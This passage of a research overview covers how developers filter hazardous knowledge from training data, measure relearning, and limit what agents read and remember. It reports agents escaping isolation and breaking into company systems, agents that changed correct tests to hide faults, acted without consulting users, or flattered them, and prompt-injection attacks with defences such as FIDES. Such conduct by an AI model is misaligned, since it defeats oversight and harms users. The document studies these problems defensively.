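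The 2.1% figure makes relearning look easier than it was, because the filter had let 3% of the Rust text through. Counting that text, the model had read 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model when it reached the halfway point. This was also a single run, but 12 smaller models trained with no documents on Rust, astronomy or Chinese gave comparable results. Eleven of them closed half the gap with 1.9–7.5% of the usual amount of text on the subject.

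Chess models that had never learned to respond to check needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as models that had learned it and then lost it, through unlearning or a long period without the signal. After unlearning by gradient ascent, 12 steps of training without the withheld moves restored most of the skill, while the same training barely changed the never-taught models. This is good evidence for preferring filtering to unlearning, and it supports using harmless fine-tuning to detect suppressed knowledge.

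### Why the gap widens while relearning gets cheaper

Filtered models fall further behind unfiltered ones as they get larger or train for longer, which makes filtering look more effective. Yet the withheld skill also becomes cheaper to regain. Marosi and Antal explain the first trend with a quantity they call effective supervision:

$$\frac{f+\tau}{1+\tau}$$

Here $f$ is the share of the skill's own examples that the developer keeps, and $\tau$ is the support from the rest of the corpus, measured relative to the skill's own examples. In chess, the result is the factor by which filtering reduces the odds of a legal reply to check, compared with a fully trained model that is equally good at predicting other moves.

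Suppose the developer keeps 10% of the examples, so $f=0.1$. Early in training, $\tau$ was about 0.15, and by the end it had fallen to about 0.015:

$$\frac{0.1+0.15}{1+0.15}\approx 0.22 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.1+0.015}{1+0.015}\approx 0.11$$

Early on, the other games made up for some of the missing examples, so keeping 10% was as good as keeping 22%, but later they made up for almost none.

The filtered model can still improve while falling further behind a fully trained model. Suppose the fully trained model's odds of a legal reply in some position improve from 9:1 to 99:1. The filtered model's odds are then about 2:1 at first and 11:1 later. Its probability of a legal reply rises from 66% to 92%, even though its odds go from about a fifth of the fully trained model's odds to a ninth.

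The amount of training needed for relearning depends on a fixed target, not on a rival that keeps improving. Marosi and Antal ask how far above the target a fully trained model with the same general progress would be, in logits (the natural logarithm of the odds, so one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7). If that model would only just reach the target, a filtered chess model needed about 30% of the tokens required to train from scratch. Each further logit reduced this share about tenfold, to roughly 3% and then 0.3%. The reduction was also about tenfold for web text, and fourfold for molecular strings. As a model improves at everything else, its distance above the target grows, so relearning takes a smaller share of the from-scratch tokens.

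Among models that scored near the bottom of the exam, the distance correctly predicted which of two would need less training to relearn the material 85% of the time. The exam score did so 53% of the time, little better than chance. An overseer comparing two filtered models by their low scores therefore learns almost nothing about which would be harder to retrain.

The formula for effective supervision predicted the results for chess and capital cities without any adjustment, but it was less accurate for six other skills, where the researchers had to fit its parameters to the data. These skills are also much narrower than the ability to carry out a laboratory procedure. Rust is probably easy to relearn because it has so much in common with other programming languages, so an overseer shouldn't expect the percentage to be the same for virology.

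### Recovery costs in protein models

Viral proteins are closer to the knowledge that overseers worry about. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered protein models on the viral sequences they had removed, until each model matched an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the compute this took in exaFLOPs ($10^{18}$ calculations each).

| Model size (weights) | To match at predicting viral sequences | To match at predicting effects of mutations |
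| --- | --- | --- |
| 35 million or fewer | Under 0.04 | Under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | Under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

The most expensive recovery would cost $47–79 in rented computing. It slightly worsened predictions for non-viral proteins, but improved predictions for viral proteins by much more. The sequence-prediction figures come mostly from viruses that infect bacteria, and recovering performance on these viruses took the most compute. In the model with 650 million weights, performance on influenza A had recovered by the first check, after at most 0.6 exaFLOPs. The overall compute figure can therefore make a filter look more durable than it is for the viruses that matter most.

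Larger protein models needed more resources to relearn, which seems to contradict the finding that progress reduces the resources needed. Much of the disagreement comes from the different targets. Marosi and Antal trained each model to a fixed level, while the protein models had to match an unfiltered model that also improved with size. The larger protein models learned faster per step, but they had a larger gap to close.

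The result also depends on whether it is measured in compute or in text. Between 650 million and 3 billion weights, the compute needed rose by a factor of three to six, but the larger model uses 4.1 times as much compute for each token. The amount of text needed may therefore have hardly changed between those two sizes, although it did grow over the full range.

The effort needed to bring a model to a fixed level of ability may fall as models improve, while the effort needed to get everything a larger model could have offered rises. The first measure is the relevant one for someone who needs a model only to be good enough for one task. It is usually also the better choice for an overseer worried about misuse, provided they can say what level would be dangerous.

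### Finding the source of a leak

If a filtered model fails one of these tests, the developer will want to know which documents taught it the answer. Data attribution estimates how much each training document contributed to a particular output. Influence functions, a prominent method, estimate how the output would change if the developer removed one document and retrained the model. Retraining once per document is impossible, so they use gradients instead:

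$$I(z,z') = g(z')^{\top} H^{-1} g(z)$$

Here $g(z)$ is the gradient for training document $z$ and $g(z')$ is the gradient for the output $z'$. $H$, the Hessian, describes how the loss curves around the model's final weights. The score is high if learning from the document would move the weights in a direction that also makes the output more likely. $H$ is far too large to calculate for a language model, so practical methods approximate it.

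In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether these scores find the right text. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that supported a particular fact or grammatical pattern. For each question that only the first model answered correctly, they looked at the ten training sentences with the highest scores.

The best version of the method worked well for some grammatical patterns. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the right pattern. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both names, and only 26% did in models trained on Wikipedia. Most mentioned just one of the names. These sentences may have influenced the answer, but a developer looking for the document that leaked a fact would have to read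 many that don't state it.

Removing the supporting sentences also reduced accuracy on facts surprisingly little, from about 20% by 3.7 percentage points in one corpus and 3.2 in the other. The filtered models got some questions right that the unfiltered models got wrong. For example, a model trained without sentences about Warsaw was less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Because gains and losses on individual questions can partly cancel out in the average, a developer should compare the models question by question.

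Keyword search is a sensible place to start because it takes little compute. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", all ten of its top-ranked sentences had the right pattern, compared with at most 30% of the top ten from influence functions. Keyword search did worse on facts in the main comparison, but that comparison ranked sentences by how much better they fit the right answer than a wrong one, which made it hard for keyword search to use the name that appeared in both answers. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the right answer alone, keyword search improved substantially. Influence functions are more useful when the developer doesn't know which words to search for.

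Both methods find documents that may have taught the model the fact, but the developer still has to confirm that they did. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this without training a whole new model. The developer returns to a checkpoint from before the model learned the fact, edits the suspected documents in the next batch of data, and repeats that part of the training. If the model still learns the fact, it has another source. The paper also found that existing ways of picking out relevant documents don't fully explain what a model knows, so this is likely to happen fairly often.

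### What a passed test allows an overseer to claim

No practical test can establish that a model lacks a piece of knowledge under every possible prompt and after every kind of training. Each test supports a narrower claim:

| Test and result | Justified claim | Remaining risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed-book: no better than a model that never had the material | The model does not readily answer these questions | Other prompts or later training may bring out the knowledge |
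| Open-book: correct answers with the document supplied | Refusal or poor reading does not explain the low closed-book score | The model can use the same facts if it finds them elsewhere |
| Limited fine-tuning: no recovery | This amount and kind of text does not restore the knowledge | Someone may use more text or train more effectively |
| Relearning cost: high compared with training from scratch | The training method tested saves little over starting again | A better method or a more capable model may lower the cost |

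A claim about relearning should state the target level of performance, the number of tokens, the compute, and how hard the text would be to get. Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding and preparing sequences, which is reasonable because most viral proteins are in public databases. For an unpublished laboratory method, getting the text could be much harder than paying for the compute.

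Even the strongest result shows only that a model has about as little knowledge of the withheld material as one never trained on it. Such a model may still be quite capable, like the chess models that had never seen a check. If the developer continues to train the model, even on only permitted text, the overseer should measure again how much training it needs to relearn the withheld material.

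## Limiting what an agent can read while it works

Control over the training data determines only what an agent knows when it starts work. As it works, the agent repeatedly searches the web, opens files or queries databases, and uses each result to choose its next step. It can therefore read a virology paper even if its training data contained none. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered questions well once they had the right abstract in their context, and an agent with a search tool can fetch that abstract itself.

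An overseer can limit what an agent reads while it works. The simplest way is to cut off its network access. Lists of permitted sources, permissions for each task, and information-flow control are progressively finer limits. A finer limit can allow the agent to do more useful work, but the overseer has to get more details right when specifying it.

### No network, and lists of sources

An agent without network access works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that contains only the files its overseer put there. As long as the isolation holds, the overseer knows everything the agent could have read. But the agent can't look up anything new. A hospital assistant without web access would keep repeating the false claim about the drug because it couldn't see the journal's retraction notice.

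A list of permitted sources restores some of this usefulness. The hospital might let the assistant open two drug databases and a dozen journals, and block everything else at the network level.

A source list controls which sites the agent can open, but on many useful sites anyone can post. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers store code and discuss faults. The agents had simple tasks, such as upvoting a post, but an attacker had planted instructions in some of the posts, a technique called prompt injection. These instructions diverted unprotected agents from the user's task in 15% to 61% of tests, depending on the model and the site. A source list would not have helped, because the agents needed the site to do their tasks.

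Lists also fail when an entry can do more than its purpose suggests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, describes a flaw in Claude Code, a programming agent. The agent needed human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but its developers had mistakenly exempted a command for testing network connections, which an attacker could use to steal secret keys. Even an ordinary search discloses information. If the hospital assistant searches for a rare diagnosis together with a patient's home town, the search company receives both.

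### Permissions for each task

A source list has to include everything any of the agent's tasks might need, but permissions for a single task can be much narrower. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but it needs nothing else on the site or in the user's browser session.

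Permissions are harder to set once the agent has started reading. An agent asked to summarize issue 745 may find that the issue depends on another one and that a good summary would cover both. The overseer could clear the agent's context and work out new permissions from scratch, which is secure but discards what the agent has read so far. If the overseer keeps the context, text that a stranger wrote in the issue may influence the decision about what else the agent can open.

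Nobody can write permissions by hand for thousands of requests a day, so software has to derive them from each request. A language model can do this, but it will sometimes be wrong. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a check is right 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes translating requests into formal rules that ordinary software enforces. According to the paper, reliably confirming that these rules match what the user meant is still an open problem.

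How much an agent needs to read also depends on how it chooses to do the job. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, write that the agent should look for an adequate plan $\pi$ such that

$$A(\pi) \subseteq G$$

where $A(\pi)$ is the set of permissions the plan requires and $G$ is the set the agent already has. Suppose a doctor asks how many patients on a ward take a certain drug. The assistant could read every patient's full record, or it could ask the prescriptions database for a count. If it plans to read the records, a system that grants only what the plan needs will still expose the whole ward.

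Often the agent can't tell what it needs until it has looked around. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting it explore within limits first, then having it ask for approval before going further. The hospital assistant might see the names of the database's tables before it gets access to anyone's data.

Withdrawing a permission stops future reads, but the agent still has whatever is already in its context or notes. Permission to read also differs from permission to share. An agent may need a patient's record to answer that patient's doctor, but it shouldn't send the record to an outside translation service. Read permissions can't prevent this, because the agent has already opened the record by the time it might send it.

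### Information-flow control

Information-flow control labels data and enforces rules on where data with each label may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent that works this way.

FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have tampered with it. The label also lists who may read the data. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any input was untrusted, and a person may read it only if they may read every input.

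Suppose doctors A, B and C may read a patient's test results, while doctors B, C and D may read a specialist's letter. If the agent writes a summary from both, the permitted readers are

$$\{A,B,C\} \cap \{B,C,D\} = \{B,C\}$$

Doctor A can't have the summary because it might reveal the letter, and doctor D can't have it because it might reveal the test results.

The program that runs the agent also keeps a label for the whole conversation, meaning the user's request and all the tool calls and results so far. In the basic version, before FIDES adds its improvements, the loop works like this:

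1. The user's request enters the conversation as trusted.
2. The model reads the conversation and proposes a tool call, such as opening the inbox. The call takes on the conversation's label.
3. The program checks the call against its rules and blocks it if it breaks one.
4. If the call passes, the tool runs and returns a labelled result. Emails, for example, might be untrusted and readable only by their senders and recipients.
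5. The result joins the conversation, and the program updates the conversation's label:

$$\ell_{\text{conversation}} \leftarrow \ell_{\text{conversation}} \sqcup \ell_{\text{result}}$$

The symbol $\sqcup$ means combining two labels in the way described above. The loop then returns to step 2.

The check in step 3 uses two main rules. An action with real consequences, such as a bank transfer, must come from a trusted conversation. A call that sends data may go ahead only if every recipient is allowed to read that data. Ordinary code applies these rules, so an attacker can't override them with persuasive text.

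Suppose an email contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The model may follow the instruction and propose a call to forward the message. But reading the email has made the conversation untrusted, and the outside recipient isn't permitted to read the message, so the program blocks the call.

### Why labels become too strict

The same check also blocks legitimate requests. If the user had asked the agent to send a manager a summary of the emails, the conversation would be just as untrusted when the agent tried to send the summary.

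In an ordinary program, an engineer can trace a result back to the variables that went into it. Nobody can do this reliably for a language model, which processes everything in its context together. It is therefore safest to assume that all of the model's output depends on all of its input.

In the doctors' example, B and C may still read what the agent writes. If it opens a rota that only C, D and E may read, only C may read what it writes after that. If it then opens a memo for A and B, no one may read anything it writes, even if its next message is just "The meeting is at three". The label can't loosen during the conversation, because everything the agent has read stays in the context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion.

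Costa and colleagues describe an approach that finds which messages influenced an answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer needs only those messages' labels. FIDES instead keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work.

When a tool returns something that would make the conversation's label stricter, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. To send a summary of three emails, for example, the planner has an isolated model with no tools summarize them, then sends the new variable that holds the summary. An instruction hidden in an email could make the summary wrong or empty, but it couldn't change the recipient or trigger another tool call.

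Some tasks depend on what the text says. If the user wants a calendar entry whenever someone emails to request a meeting, the planner needs to find out whether an email includes a request. It can get a yes or no from the isolated model and read only that answer, so the email's author controls just one bit of what the planner reads.

Letting an agent read even one bit from a source can be unsafe. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft has approval for external release. A "yes" could lead the workflow to send confidential data outside the organisation, so the system also has to check that the source has the authority to approve the release.

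The planner can also open a variable and read the full text. The conversation then takes on that text's label, and the program may block many of the agent's later actions.

### Limits on learning and limits on acting

These methods differ in whether they restrict what the agent learns or only what it can do with the information:

| Limit | What the agent can learn | What it can do or disclose afterwards |
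| --- | --- | --- |
| No network | Only what is in the files it has | Nothing outside the sandbox |
| Source list | Anything on a listed source | Restricted only by where it can connect |
| Task permissions | Only what the task's read permissions cover | Only what the task's write and send permissions cover |
| Labels and checks | Anything its tools can open | Less and less as it reads more restricted data |
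| Hidden variables | The planner sees only names and short answers unless it opens a variable, but the isolated model reads the text | More than with labels alone, because the conversation's label stays looser |

An overseer therefore can't rely on labels to keep an agent from learning something. The agent could read a detailed virology protocol, and the labels would matter only when it tried to use a tool. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless and don't check them. That makes sense when the system is meant to protect the user, but not when the worry is what the user might do with the answer. They note that a developer could also apply the checks to replies.

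An agent's behaviour can also reveal information. Suppose the hospital assistant books a cancer clinic appointment only when a test is positive. Anyone who can see the calendar learns the result, even though the agent copied nothing from the test. FIDES doesn't prevent such leaks. Preventing them would mean blocking nearly every publicly visible action once the agent had read something secret.

The rules in the experiments were also looser than the doctors' example suggests. A tool that sends data had to satisfy only one of the two rules, so in a trusted conversation the agent could send the summary to doctor A after all. This lets users share confidential information when they mean to, but it doesn't protect them if the agent misunderstands the request.

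### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, along with prompt injection attacks. The table shows results with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The completion rates are from tests without attacks, and the last column counts successful attacks in separate tests.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack (workplace chat) | Successful attacks |
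| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Labels and checks stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, but its average completion rate over the four settings fell from 84% to 42%. Hiding untrusted text, as FIDES does, raised the average to 50%. With o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

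Some of the failures happened because the rules worked as intended. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for instance to make a payment, and an attacker could have written the file. Other failures happened because the model confused variable names or opened things it didn't need.

One of the successes is more worrying, because the agent acted on less evidence than was available. The user had asked it to change a password if it saw a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' subject lines, and the agent decided that a large payment was suspicious without looking at them. It then changed the password, and the benchmark counted the task as complete.

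The perfect security result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The overseer of a real system has to choose the labels without knowing the attacks, and wrongly marking a single field as trusted could let an attack through.

### The cost in human approvals

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, think these comparisons leave out an important benefit of protection, which is that the agent can do more without a person's approval. Companies rarely let an unprotected agent act freely. GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, can read files by itself in one common editor but asks the user to approve other tool calls. An unprotected agent may complete more tasks, but it needs a person to approve its actions along the way.

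They therefore measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most $k$ approvals each:

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ approvals}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and completes eight. Of those eight, five need no approval, two need one each, and one needs four. The agent scores 50% at $k=0$, 70% at $k=1$, and 80% with no limit, where it uses six approvals in total.

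The agent Prudentia builds on FIDES. Its planner receives the rules for each tool and the label of its conversation, and it must state a reason before opening a variable. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which marks the text as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks that each require a trusted conversation, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls.

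The table gives the AgentDojo results with GPT-5, averaged over five runs. The approvals are totals over all completed tasks, and for Prudentia they include endorsements.

| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent, with approval for every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
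| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia needed roughly one approval for every ten tasks it completed, while the ordinary agent needed about three for every four. But the gain depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without approval than FIDES (42.5% versus 50.3%) and needed more approvals (23.8 versus 7.8). With that model, it cost about 4 to 6 US cents per task, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for an ordinary agent with labels and checks. Kolluri and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce this cost.

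The totals count an endorsement and an approval equally, although an endorsement can be a much bigger decision. A person approving a payment checks one amount and one recipient, while a person endorsing an email has to judge that nothing in it will mislead the agent later. If they endorse an email that contains an attacker's instructions, the program will treat those instructions as trusted. The experiment counted approvals in tests without attacks and assumed that people would stop any harmful call, so it doesn't show how often someone would endorse a malicious email.

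In the Reddit and GitLab tests, Prudentia resisted every attack without asking for approval. With every model, it completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent, and usually more, because it never read the planted instructions that distracted the other agent. These were easy cases, since an agent can upvote a post without knowing what it says. They still show that reducing an agent's informational autonomy, by having it read less, can sometimes let it act more freely.

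### Relying on a single boundary

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's models got past the controls isolating them from the internet during cybersecurity evaluations, and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks.

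The evaluations relied heavily on isolation and ran with reduced safeguards, so there was less to stop the agents once they escaped. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the escape doesn't rule out containment, because the controls didn't cover every route open to the agents. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI also concludes that it needs to work on the models' alignment as well as strengthen safeguards.

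Trust labels would be a poor substitute for isolation here. Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to stop outsiders who tamper with data, and they assume that the agent's own model is trustworthy. If an agent looks for forbidden information while its conversation contains no untrusted text, its calls can pass the trust check. The overseer still needs to limit what the agent can open and enforce those limits in more than one place.

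The hospital could limit its assistant's network access to listed journals, have the records system check which patients each request concerns, and allow outgoing messages only to approved recipients. If a mistake in the journal list let the assistant reach an outside website, the records system would still block access to other patients' files, and the message check could stop the assistant from posting the file it had already read. This works only if the controls can fail separately, because one stolen password could disable them all if they depend on the same administrator account.

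## Controlling what an agent remembers

Permissions and labels control what an agent reads during a task, and most of that text disappears when the session ends. Persistent memory keeps some of it, so an agent with fixed weights can still learn by writing a record after one task and retrieving it during a later one.

### Learning from feedback with fixed weights

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) measured how much this kind of learning can help on 97 customer-service tasks from the banking section of τ-bench, a test for agents that use software tools. Another language model plays the customer. The agent has to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents, and it succeeds only if the bank's database ends up in the correct state.

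Each agent attempted every task four times. One version had no memory. Another was told after each conversation whether it had succeeded, and wrote itself a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that". A third also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded.

| Model | No memory | Learned only whether it succeeded | Also received corrections |
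| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 0.064 | 0.103 | 0.170 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.248 | Not tested | 0.397 |

These averages include the first attempt, when the agent had no lesson about the task yet. With corrections, Sonnet 5 completed 26 of the 97 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth. Without memory, its results stayed about the same across attempts.

τ-bench also has a stricter measure, pass^k, which estimates how often an agent would succeed in all of $k$ attempts. A task that the agent completed $c$ times out of four contributes

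$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{4}{k}$$

An agent that fails once, learns the rule and then succeeds three times scores 3/4 at $k=1$, 3/6 at $k=2$ and 0 at $k=4$. This is why Mistral Large scored 0.031 at $k=4$ in all three versions, even though corrections helped it complete many more tasks. For an agent that is supposed to improve, pass^1, the share of all attempts that succeed, is the more useful figure.

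It is less clear how general the lessons were. The agent received the correct actions for a task and then attempted the same task again, although the simulated customer's wording varied. Tablan and colleagues argue that the agents were not just storing answers, partly because each model also did better when it read the other's memories. Mistral Large's score rose from 0.064 to 0.289 this way. But the second model faced the same 97 tasks, so stored answers would have helped it too. When an agent first attempted the later tasks, its memory already held lessons from most of the others, yet first attempts went about as well as they did without memory. So although the study is good evidence that agents can learn to handle recurring situations, it is weak evidence that they learn to handle new ones.

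The feedback was also free of errors, whereas at a real bank some feedback would be late, missing or wrong. Each version ran only once, and all three researchers work for the company that makes Spark, the memory system in the study.

### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

Feedback can be accurate and still teach an agent something harmful. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated a customer-service agent that kept records of its conversations and customers' ratings. They tested it on ten questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its rate of unsafe answers jumped. The logs showed that it had recently received a high rating after refunding a customer who had made an unreasonable request. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. The rating accurately measured the customer's satisfaction, but not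 whether the business owed a refund.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback followed by a new request. In one medical case, the history favoured reassuring patients, and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Seven models gave no unsafe answers without the histories, but an average of 71.8% of their answers were unsafe when the histories were included. The researchers wrote these histories to encourage a bad shortcut, so the figure shows how easily memory can mislead a model but doesn't measure how often it will do so in normal use.

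*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) repeated this kind of test with 11 newer models. The averages below are calculated from its results for each model. The last column shows the results with an added prompt intended to make the agents more careful.

| Area | Unsafe without memory | Unsafe with memory | Unsafe with memory and a cautionary prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
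| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Memory can't explain all of the sales failures, because the models failed nearly half of the sales cases without it. Results also differed widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any condition, while GPT-5.2 failed every sales and service case once it had the histories. The prompt stopped GPT-5.2's failures in sales but made no difference in service. Two other models failed more sales cases with the prompt, though this could be chance because there were so few cases per area.

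Memories of successful work can also weaken an agent's refusals. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, repair real software faults and summarise the strategies that worked. They then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the summaries and 54.4% with them. Instructing the agent to treat its memories as references and to decide independently raised the refusal rate with summaries to 66.9%.

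Experience doesn't always make an agent less safe. Liu and colleagues ran agents for 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and let them edit their own core instructions. They then gave one agent's edited instructions to four models and tried 30 prompt injection attacks on each. The attacks' success rate fell for all four, from 53% to 33% for the weakest model. This may be because many popular posts on the site were about security. Agents on a site full of bad advice might well have become more vulnerable.

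### Notes that say more than the experience supports

An agent's memory can cause harm even without an attacker or a misleading reward. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) describes how harm can start with reasonable requests from users. For example, a user asks an agent to delete some test results, the agent asks for confirmation, and the user replies that there is no need to check. The agent then writes a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

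In a later session, the user asks the agent to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the problem in all ten trials without the note and applied the configuration in all ten trials with it.

Liang and colleagues created such notes from 20 minor coding chores, then tested the agents on high-stakes tasks with a hidden reason to consult the user. For comparison, some agents received the original conversation instead of their note about it. The table shows how often five models acted without consulting the user in 100 everyday situations, such as cancelling a care visit.

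| Model | No memory | Original conversation | Agent's own note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Two separate errors contribute to these results. To describe them, Liang and colleagues write $\text{sc}(H)$ for the situations in which the original history $H$ justifies a lesson, and $\text{sc}(m)$ for the situations that the memory $m$ claims to cover. A note is too broad if

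$$\text{sc}(m) \setminus \text{sc}(H) \neq \varnothing$$

meaning that it covers at least one situation the history doesn't justify. Permission to delete test results without asking does not justify sending money without asking. The other error happens during reading, when an agent applies a memory outside its stated limits. The original conversation is an accurate record, so the failures in the middle column, beyond those that happen without memory, come from this second error.

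Other models rated 93% of 599 notes in the study as broader than the instruction behind them. But these ratings predicted harm poorly. Notes rated near the narrow end of the scale still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. So even when an agent's notes seem sensible, an overseer still needs to test how the agent behaves with them.

Memories of correct work caused similar problems in programming. The agents first repaired outdated tests for programs that worked correctly. They then met 50 cases where a correct test had caught a fault in the program. In one, a faulty permission check gave administrator rights to an unknown type of user. With its own notes from ten repairs, Sonnet 5 changed the test to hide the fault in 82% of trials, compared with 3% without memory and 1% with the original conversations. For this model, at least, keeping the conversations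 would have been much safer than keeping its notes.

Users' emotional requests also had lasting effects. After upset users asked for kindness, the notes made Sonnet 4.6 choose the user's weaker poem over a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. After users asked for stricter feedback, Opus 4.7 reported nonexistent flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from 1%. These notes accurately recorded what a person wanted on one occasion, as a memory system is supposed to do.

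Every later task was deliberately outside the situation that had produced the memory, and the harness loaded each memory automatically. Real agents retrieve a few records from many, so they may have this problem less often. Five of the six models tested also come from one company. Still, none of these memories was malicious, so the results show that blocking malicious content is not enough.

### Checking a memory before the agent can use it

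A write gate is a check that a proposed memory must pass before the system stores it. Suppose a bank's assistant charges a customer £5 for a transfer. She objects that her account is exempt, and a clerk confirms it. The bank had waived her transfer fees until the end of December to settle a complaint. The assistant refunds the £5 and proposes a memory: "When a customer disputes a transfer fee, refund it." This rule would apply to every customer, although the clerk confirmed an exemption only for her account.

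A full set of checks would handle it like this:

1. *Proposal.* The assistant puts the rule in a queue that agents can't search.
2. *Provenance.* The memory software attaches the conversation, the clerk's confirmation, the date and the identifiers of any older memories the assistant had used. The software should do this itself, because the model might misremember its sources.
3. *Evidence.* A checker, which could be another model, compares the proposal with those records. They confirm that the refund was right, so a checker that looks only at the outcome would accept the rule.
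4. *Scope.* The checker compares the cases the rule covers with the cases the evidence supports. The evidence supports one account until December, so the rule fails.
5. *Approval.* A person reviews any revised rule that could lead to payments, deletions or changes in access. Less important memories can pass automatically.
6. *Storage.* The waiver goes into the customer's own record. The shared memory gets a more modest rule: "Check the account for a waiver before answering a fee dispute."
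7. *Expiry.* The record of the waiver stops applying on 31 December.
8. *Rollback.* The system keeps the previous version and a list of everything it later derives from the new memory.

The scope check catches the mistake because it requires evidence about the other accounts. Without it, customers' ratings might even seem to confirm the rule. Customers like refunds, so an agent that learns from their ratings would receive good feedback each time it applied the rule, like the service agent in the simulation by Shao and colleagues.

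Spark already uses several of these steps. It saves nothing until the conversation is over, so that an agent can't store a confident mistake halfway through. If the agent knows only that it failed, it may record what to avoid but must not guess the right answer. When the agent has a correction, a program rejects any rule that leaves out important details, such as the name of the product. The agent's instructions also forbid it to state facts that no tool result supports.

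However, one of Spark's sensible privacy rules could worsen the problem in the bank example. Under this rule, the agent must not save names or account numbers and must look for a reusable pattern. But in the bank example, the account number limits the lesson to one customer. Removing it protects the customer but could leave a lesson that seems to apply to everyone. The separate customer record in step 6 avoids this, provided that only agents serving that customer have permission to read it.

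The gate also has to cover every place an agent can save something. The agents Liu and colleagues studied on Moltbook saved what they learned in new text files, logs, code, skill files and their core instructions. A check on the main memory database would have missed most of these.

### A proposed framework and its weak points

The Stability and Safety Governed Memory framework, which Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose, puts controls on both writing and reading. Its write gate compares a proposed update $\Delta M$ with a protected set of core facts:

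$$M_t = \begin{cases} M_{t-1} & \text{if } \Delta M \text{ contradicts the core facts} \\ M_{t-1} \cup \Delta M & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

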